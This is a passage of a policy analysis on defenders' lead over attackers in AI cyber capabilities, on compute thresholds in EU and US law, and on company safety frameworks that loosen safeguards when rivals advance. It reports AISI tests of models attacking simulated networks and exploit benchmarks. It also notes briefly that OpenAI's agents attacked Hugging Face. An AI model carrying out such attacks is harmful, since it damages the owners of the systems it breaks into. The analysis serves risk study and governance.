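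The ledger listed two findings as duplicates in September and more than 1,650 in November, which hints that different people find the same flaws. Garrity had predicted an increase, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it first. Some of the duplicates may be Anthropic's own repeated reports. To the extent that searches overlap, each repair removes a flaw an attacker would probably have found, which supports the case for defence by stronger models. But overlap also means that an attacker could find the flaws still waiting in the queue.

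### Open-weight models a few months later

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long defenders have before comparable capabilities become available without safeguards. It tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For each, AISI looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

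The first test consisted of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI then ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier when it was released. The lag of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September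 2025.

The open models were also cheaper to use. A full run on the network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and running the models elsewhere may cost more or less. The open models' safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

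AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to tune them for the tasks. It has only a few simulated networks, so it gives them less weight than the short tasks. It also warns that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI limits the finding to cyber tasks, so the lag of four to seven months is not evidence of how soon open models can help someone make a virus.

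Epoch AI later estimated the lag at six to seven months, which suggests that it has not kept shrinking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases this estimate on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The two organisations use different tests, so the difference may not mean that open models have fallen further behind.

### The wide gap for Kimi K3

Another July evaluation seems to show a much larger lead. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot had launched on 16 July and planned to release with open weights by the end of the month. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models.

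ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in browser software and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved the most serious kind of attack on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

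A model can match one released only a few months earlier and still score far below the current best, because the best models can improve a lot in that time. Kimi K3's 17 steps were slightly more than the average of 16 for Opus 4.6, which came out in February. On this network, Kimi K3 was therefore about five months behind, within the range that AISI had found. During those five months, the leading score rose from 16 steps to 28.5.

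When the leading models improve faster, a model that trails them by a fixed number of months has a larger gap in capability. In February AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks between about a third and a little over half as long as the leaders can. If the length doubled every two months instead, the same model could complete tasks only between a tenth and a quarter as long.

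The lag may also be longer for some skills than for others. Z.ai claimed in August that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, slightly more than the 83.8% it reported for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Z.ai also reported scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into an attack. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* notes that nobody had independently verified these scores. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the pattern, since closed models' filters block requests about advanced attacks, but this is conjecture.

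If the pattern is real, it helps defenders, who mostly need to find flaws. An open-weight model may already do that about as well as the best closed ones, while attackers need the skill that has spread more slowly. But GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the institutes' test, and only two months after its release, Z.ai reported 54% for GLM-5.3. Even if Z.ai's figure is generous, that skill may not stay scarce for long.

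For the relative argument, the lag matters more than the gap because it determines how long defenders have to repair a flaw before attackers can exploit it. The gap shows how many other flaws only the best models can exploit.

### From a repair to a safer computer

After a model finds a flaw, users are not protected until a maintainer repairs it, the new version reaches them, and they install it. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530, however, and the average presumably leaves out the rest.

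An Anthropic researcher reported a flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, and the Linux developers published repaired versions in mid-October. Most organisations get Linux from a distributor that packages and tests it. Two of the largest, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their systems as vulnerable on 31 October, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Their customers had to wait at least two weeks for the usual update.

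Old software adds to the delay. Many companies run versions that are several years old because an upgrade might break something else, and a fix for the newest version may not work on older ones. IBM and Red Hat have a joint programme that rewrites fixes for older versions. In Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026), they report finding and fixing more than 400 previously unknown flaws this way. Companies are still exposed until they apply the fixes.

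A published repair can also help attackers, because it shows roughly where the flaw is. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox after the developers had published the repairs but before users had received them. The attacker's model did not have to discover the flaws, because a skilled person or somebody with a better model had already found them. Once a repair is public, a lead in finding flaws no longer protects people who haven't installed it.

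### A four-month lag and three repair times

Suppose defenders get a new frontier model and immediately use it to find a flaw. Four months later, attackers get an open-weight model that can find and exploit the same flaw. If *L* is the attackers' lag and *R* is the time before a user installs the repair, both in months, the user is exposed for

*R* − *L* months

or not at all if *R* is less than *L*. The table also shows a lag of seven months, the upper end of AISI's range.

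| When the user installs the repair | Exposure with a 4-month lag | Exposure with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| After one month | None, with 3 months to spare | None, with 6 months to spare |
| After one year | 8 months | 5 months |
| Never | From month 4 onwards, with no end | From month 7 onwards, with no end |

The relative argument holds fully for the first user and partly for the second, who gains a month of safety from every extra month of lag. For the third, the danger is permanent once it starts, and a longer lag only delays it.

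Now suppose 1,000 computers have the flaw. Owners repair 700 of them after one month and 250 after a year, and never repair the other 50. With a lag of four months, attackers can reach 300 computers when their model arrives. Over five years, the 250 computers repaired late are exposed for 8 months each and the 50 unrepaired ones for 56 months each, a total of 4,800 computer-months. If the lag were a full year, the total would fall to 2,400, all of it from the 50 unrepaired computers. Tripling the defenders' lead only halves the exposure, and eliminating it would take a lead of the full five years.

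Real defenders also need time to find and report flaws. If a maintainer hears of a flaw five months after it is found, as happened with most of Project Glasswing's findings, even a user who installs the repair a month later is exposed for two months. Publishing the repair protects users who install it promptly, but it may expose slower users earlier. If the repair comes out after one month and attackers can work from it at once, the user who waits a year is exposed for 11 months instead of 8.

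### When better models appear

Mythos Preview is no longer at the frontier. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder simulated network, with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. The two newest OpenAI models in the test took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

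The test has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no person or AI was responding to the attack, and the computers lacked the security updates issued since September. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the network's design, cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

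The lead seems to matter for a well-protected network. GPT-5.6 Sol could not take control of this network but its successors could, so the first people to get a new frontier model may be able to attack systems that were safe the month before. If defenders get the model first and fix the vulnerabilities it finds, the danger from that model will fall, and may be quite low by the time an open-weight model catches up.

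The Last Ones represents a different kind of target, a small network with weak defences. The success of newer models does not protect real networks like this. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and it will still be able to do so when it is several years behind the frontier. The danger falls only if the owners of such networks improve their defences, which they could have done without a frontier model.

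Wider access makes this danger worse, as it does with biological weapons, but a cyberattacker needs no laboratory, and an attempt may cost less than $50. One person can also try many targets. If a model succeeds against one weak network in ten, a criminal who attacks 200 can expect to get into about 20. Real networks will differ from AISI's simulation, and failed attempts may alert the police, but an attacker with an old model can make up for a low success rate by attacking more networks.

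Most of these break-ins would be crimes rather than catastrophes. The harm depends on which computers remain exposed. Fifty forgotten office machines and fifty machines that control a power grid would count the same in the example above, but an attack on the grid machines could black out a region. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the organisations it added to Glasswing in June could affect more than 100 million people. If such systems cannot be updated, a model that can attack them has reached an absolute threshold and stays above it until someone protects them in another way.

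A relative threshold therefore suits software whose users install patches before attackers catch up. To apply one safely, a developer or government would need to know how many important systems are still unpatched, which they can't work out from the lag or the gap. Once that number was small enough, they could move a model that had fallen behind the frontier to a lower danger category.

After the December test, the National Cyber Security Centre advised dealing with flaws within hours rather than days. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the Centre recommended taking old systems offline if an organisation can't scan, patch or monitor them effectively. An attacker can't reach a disconnected computer over the internet, whichever model they use.

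## Compute thresholds in law

A regulator can't test every new model for skill with viruses or software flaws, so lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have used training computation to decide which models need closer attention. Heim and Koessler defend this choice in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). The company that supplies the chips can check how much computation a developer used without learning the developer's secrets, and a high threshold spares small firms because it is expensive to reach. One NVIDIA A100 chip can perform at most 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, so about a thousand of them would have to run at full speed for a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

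Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve only as an initial filter. A developer whose model crosses one would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards it needs. This works well for large models that turn out to be harmless, but it misses dangerous models below the threshold because their developers never have to test them.

### A relative definition and a fixed number

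The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This definition sets a relative threshold and doesn't mention any particular harmful task.

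The definition doesn't specify a date for the comparison, so a lawyer might argue that it refers to the leading models of 2024, when the Act entered into force. In a set of questions and answers, however, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, attributes systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or to others with an equivalent impact. A December 2024 version, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), adds that the models in this class may change as the state of the art advances and as society adapts. Only society's adaptation would justify moving an absolute threshold.

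Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls this an "initial threshold" and treats computation as only one approximation of capability. Yet the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the requirement to match the most advanced models the "compute threshold condition", as though exceeding the compute threshold and matching those models were the same.

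They coincide only for some models:

| Model | Among the most advanced? | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new leading model | Yes | Yes | Covered |
| A former leader, now two years old | No | Yes | Presumed to be covered, though it no longer fits the definition |
| A new, unusually efficient model that equals the leaders | Yes | No | Covered by the definition, but without the presumption |
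| A new small model that equals the leaders of two years ago | No | No | Outside, unless the Commission designates it |

The small model in the last row matters most for misuse. If the leading models of two years ago could guide a novice through making a known virus, the small model may be able to as well, and its developer may have published its parameters.

The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. But the model must have capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. A model that newer ones have overtaken no longer has equivalent capabilities, so the Commission would have to rely on its impact. The criteria for designation include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A small open-weight model might have few users and still be enough for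 one attacker. A court might accept a foreseeable epidemic as a sufficient impact, since the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health, but the Act's wording doesn't guarantee that.

A model that once led the field may stay in the systemic-risk class long after others have overtaken it, as it would under an absolute threshold. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that its model will meet it. The developer can then argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission designated the model individually, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Article 52 gives no such right for a model that entered the class by crossing 10²⁵ FLOP.

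Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### A fixed amount of computation is not a fixed capability

The law's FLOP threshold is fixed, but developers get more out of each operation every year. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. If the computation needed for it falls by a factor of *r* each year, a developer can reach it with 10²⁵ FLOP after ln 10 ÷ ln *r* years, by the same formula as for falling costs. From then on, a new model can have the capability without triggering the presumption. The rates below come from the range of published estimates,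 including the central guess of about 20-fold.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Computation needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 20 times | 9 months | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |

At the slowest rate, the threshold still covers, for two years, most models that have the capability, which might be long enough to set up screening of DNA orders. At the fastest rate, it starts to miss them after little more than half a year. If the capability first appears at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold starts to miss models after about eight months, even at the slowest rate.

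Developers can also substantially improve a model after the main training run without using much more computation. Heim and Koessler report that this later training usually takes about 1% as much computation as the main run. The largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. Improvements after the main run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the main run and adds 1%, the total is still below 10²⁵, but the model might perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

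Those estimates date from 2024. Heim and Koessler would still count only the main run, partly because later training adds little computation and developers repeat it too often to measure it each time. The EU counts everything intended to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which makes it a little harder to avoid the threshold deliberately. But if a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's answers, Recital 111 doesn't list the stronger model's computation among the things to count. The small model can gain some of the stronger model's ability while adding little to its own total.

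### How many models will cross the line

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year, because developers keep increasing the size of their training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models such thresholds will cover. Kumar and Manning started with Epoch AI's database of notable models. A model qualifies if, for example, it has more than 1,000 citations, cost over $1 million to train or has over a million monthly users. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023, leaving out 2024 because the data for that year were probably incomplete.

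Their method estimates the total computation available for AI and then divides it among models. They expect the total to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This is a weighted average of another researcher's forecast of 3.4 and the historical growth of 6.3 in training computation, with the forecast given three times the weight. They assume that developers will use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, running models for customers and other uses.

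To divide the training computation, they rely on a pattern in the historical data. If the largest model in a given year takes *M* FLOP to train, the share of that year's training computation that goes to models of size *m* or smaller is roughly

(*m* ÷ *M*)^*k*

where *k* lies between 0.9 and 1.1. With *k* = 1, models less than a tenth of the size of the largest one receive 10% of the computation between them, and models within a factor of ten receive the other 90%. The 2023 data fit this well. Google's Gemini Ultra was the largest model that year, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and models within a factor of ten of it took 90% of the computation.

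Kumar and Manning also have to guess how much of each year's training computation goes into the largest model. Past shares ranged from about 10% to 50%, apart from one outlier. For 2025 to 2028 they mostly use values between 5% and 50%, favouring lower values because they expect more companies to train very large models. The guess strongly affects the result, because at most two developers can train at the largest scale if each run takes half of the computation, but up to twenty can if it takes 5%. A program then draws models of each size at random until it has used up the computation for that size, and repeats the simulation 1,000 times.

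| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The table gives median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The totals include every model released up to that date, whereas the last column counts only one year's releases. The differences between successive median totals are easier to compare with that column, and suggest about 22 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. By 2028 the EU's threshold would cover roughly three times as many new models a year as a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run.

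Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% range. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from the same years, though they call the result considerable evidence for the forecast. For the end of 2024, their method gave 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with Epoch's count of 24. That result is more encouraging, although they had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value.

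The totals are probably too low, because Epoch's database leaves out models that meet none of its criteria. The number of models the EU will regulate may also differ from these totals. Some developers offer their models only in China, and the Act may not apply to image generators or to models that were on the market before August 2025. But companies that modify someone else's model may have their own duties under the Act. It is safer to conclude that the number of covered models will keep growing, probably by more each year.

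### Thresholds that follow the largest training run

A regulator could limit how many models its rules cover by using what Kumar and Manning call a frontier-connected threshold, which moves with the largest training run so far. In their example, the regulator finds the existing model trained with the most computation and, for the next three months, places extra requirements on any new model trained with at least a tenth as much. About 15 new models a year would qualify, so the regulator's staffing needs would be fairly predictable, and the burden would fall mostly on companies that can afford very large training runs.

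The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute may vary more than the forecast suggests. Kumar and Manning assume that developers will keep dividing compute among models in the same proportions relative to the largest one, which would keep this number nearly constant however fast total compute grows. The number was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, so a regulator would have to plan for some years with many more models than others.

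The greater cost is that dangerous models escape sooner. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the computation used for leading models. Suppose the largest run grows fourfold each year, while the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold. If the capability first appears in the largest model of its day, the gap between the computation it needs and the largest run widens by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 each year. New models with the capability can fall below a tenth of the largest run after

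ln 10 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years

or 11 months. Under a fixed threshold at a tenth of the original model's computation, it would take 2.1 years. If efficiency improves 60-fold a year, the difference is small, at five months compared with seven.

The median forecast is that three models will exceed 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2028. The frontier-connected threshold would then be at least 10²⁷ FLOP. Only 27 models would exceed 10²⁷, and the other 138 models above 10²⁵ FLOP would be below the threshold. How the law treats those 138 depends on whether the regulator checks each model against the threshold once or repeatedly. With repeated checks, a model would no longer be subject to the obligations once the frontier had moved far enough ahead, even if it could still help someone make a virus.

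If a law applies a relative threshold only once, when a model is trained, older models keep their obligations, but a new model of the same size and ability has none. For example, if the largest run is 10²⁶ FLOP this year and 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two years, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP this year is covered, but one trained with the same compute in two years is not. The later model would probably also be more capable, because of better algorithms.

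Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between a fixed compute threshold and one tied to the frontier depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of computation or the amount relative to the frontier. A threshold tied to the frontier makes sense for models that find new software flaws. It is a poor way to keep novices from obtaining known viruses, because it stops covering new models that could help them do so at about the time many more people can get those models.

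### Raising or lowering the number

The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold through a delegated act, which updates part of a law without a full legislative procedure. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons.

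It isn't clear whether a legal compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a given capability takes less computation. But cheaper computation also brings more small developers above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Evidence that the models above the threshold are harmless, or that society has become better at coping with attacks, would also be a reason to raise it.

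Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that tracks the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years if efficiency improves threefold a year. A threshold that tracks the largest training run would rise to 1.6 × 10²⁶ over the same period if that run grows fourfold a year, making it 144 times as high as the first. Raising the threshold would fit the Act's definition better, because a growing share of the models above 10²⁵ FLOP are far from the most advanced. Lowering it would better address concern about a fixed dangerous capability, although it would cover even more models.

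The Commission has so far not changed the threshold. In October 2025, Erben, Negele and colleagues proposed regular reviews in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* so that the threshold could change with the technology. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a press report about an internal note. By April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and EU governments. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

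Amendments to the EU AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 mostly gave companies more time to meet separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. They did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The consolidated text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could either exclude some models or keep them in scope with lighter duties and hire more staff. For catastrophic misuse, lighter duties are the better choice. A developer of an ordinary model above 10²⁵ FLOP might only have to notify the regulator and run a short set of tests for dangerous capabilities. A model that failed the tests would need full safeguards whatever its rank. Models below the threshold would still not be covered. Heim and Koessler suggest combining computation with the number of users, and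 a regulator could extend this idea by testing the most widely downloaded open-weight models regardless of how much computation went into them.

### American thresholds

American rules have mostly used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models above that level to notify the government, explain how they protected the model's parameters and share the results of red-teaming. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

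Even the lower number was high for some specialised biological models. AlphaFold's 10²⁰ FLOP is only a thousandth of it.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls meant to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI. It restricted the export of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold officials could adjust. The framework did not control open-weight models, and it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, so the level at which controls began could rise whenever someone published the weights of a stronger model. In May 2025, shortly before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework.

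The exemption made sense for export controls, because restricting a closed model achieves little if foreign buyers can download a better one. But it would have been a bad test of danger, because closed models that could help a novice make a virus would have become exempt once the best open-weight model could do the same.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses much the same tests and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

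A revenue test spares small companies compliance costs, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. In the earlier example of three developers who reach Capability X, these laws might cover the large investor. The company with $1 million and the individual with $10,000 would fall outside both the computation and revenue tests, even after their models reached the same capability.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 partly closed this gap. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. That clause did not cover a distilled model whose computation cost $1 million, or a model whose developer had reached the same level of capability independently.

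## Company rules that compare risk with competitors

Developers write many of the rules for dangerous models themselves. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own published safety frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, but the developers decide what to promise in them. Most frameworks require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. Some let the developer weaken those safeguards if a rival has released a similarly capable model without them.

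In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) looked for company frameworks that compare risk with competitors' models. At least six of the thirteen frameworks published by then did so, explicitly or by implication: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Other industries rarely let a company relax its safety measures because a competitor is less safe. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths. European transport regulation does include a relative rule, but it raises standards by requiring new systems to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

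### What the clauses allow

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises that it will first confirm rigorously that the risk has changed, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause that same month.

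Anthropic's clause was much narrower at first. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the American government for regulation. The Frontier Model Forum says Anthropic also committed to safeguards more conservative than the other developer's.

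The words "about to" matter because an attacker can't use a model that doesn't exist yet. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues warned against counting competitors' expected systems when assessing risk. If companies did this, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

Neither clause changes the capability threshold. OpenAI classes a model as High if it gives novices meaningful help with a known virus, regardless of how many rivals offer the same help. Only the required safeguards can change. Meta's 2025 framework instead made the comparison part of the threshold. A model was "critical" only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model.

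Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and a novice could make a virus with guidance from either model but not without one. Read literally, Meta's test would class neither model as critical, because the novice could use the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in liability law. In their example, a worker spends time in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at its mine. Some courts would still hold every company liable. Williams and colleagues think AI developers might face similar claims, especially developers that introduced a safeguard and later weakened it.

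| Framework | What another developer's model can change | Main limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards for a High or Critical model | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully; safeguards stay stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Safeguards for a model past a threshold | Anthropic's added risk must be small; safeguards stay stronger than the rival's |
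| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security against theft of the model | The other model must be public, similarly capable and less secure |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the model counts as critical | The catastrophe must not depend on this particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | How much uplift the model provides | The comparison covers available tools, including open-weight models |

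In the February 2025 version of its rules, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in the September version, but still considered some protections to be of limited use to society unless the whole industry adopted them.

### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February. The old policy required the company to bring its models' absolute risk down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it also included a commitment to pause. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the risk to society depends on every developer. The new policy lists both the safeguards Anthropic believes each capability threshold calls for and those it plans to adopt itself.

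According to Firstpost, Anthropic confirmed that it would drop its commitment to pause training or delay release when a model's abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. It blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Requiring a lead before a developer pauses makes sense for some purposes. If the leading developer pauses, the world has longer to prepare before a new capability first appears, and the developer has room to wait. If a rival is level with it, the capability may appear at about the same time anyway. But a lead doesn't measure what attackers can use. If a rival matched Anthropic's best model but kept it on well-protected servers behind strong filters, Anthropic would lose its lead even though attackers had gained nothing.

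In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will now rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He would still rather a company admit this openly than quietly break its promises later.

Later in the year, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch. Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. The company could still choose to wait after dropping the commitment, but it was harder for outsiders to predict when it would.

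OpenAI's clause appears to be unchanged, as the company does not seem to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for meeting legal requirements and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August, after its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattack, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It still applied the existing version when it classed Astra as Critical on 1 September (*Path to Astra*). Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned work on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs.

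At the end of November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for common safety standards across the industry as another way to deal with careless rivals, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They mentioned the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's own pause in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models. Common standards would let a company be cautious without falling behind its rivals, so it would have less reason to use a clause like OpenAI's.

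### Why one company's restraint may achieve little

Suppose a rival publishes the parameters of a model that can help a novice make a virus, and OpenAI has an equally capable model behind filters. An attacker blocked by the filters can download the rival's model instead. If every blocked attacker did this, OpenAI's filters would prevent no attacks, but they would still block some honest researchers and cost money to run.

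Some safeguards require a lot of computation. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new system for monitoring its own models during training and testing used roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitored. If a company adopts such measures and its competitors don't, it has less computation left for research and customers.

Anthropic's argument applies to development as well as release. In its new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic warns that if careful developers stop while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

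This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the developers who get ahead are less careful, and that restraint greatly weakens a company's competitive position. Williams and colleagues give reasons to think restraint may weaken it less than it seems. A reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, help a company prepare for future regulation, and protect it after an accident.

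The argument is most convincing for protection against theft. Anyone able to steal a leading developer's model can almost certainly find and run an equally capable open-weight one, so extra security for the closed model keeps little from the thief. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, appears to allow this comparison for security measures when the other model is open. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows it for safeguards against misuse.

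### What a company would have to prove

Williams and colleagues break the decision into three steps. The company must establish that the other model has passed the capability threshold, that the other model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. None of the frameworks explains how the company would establish these points.

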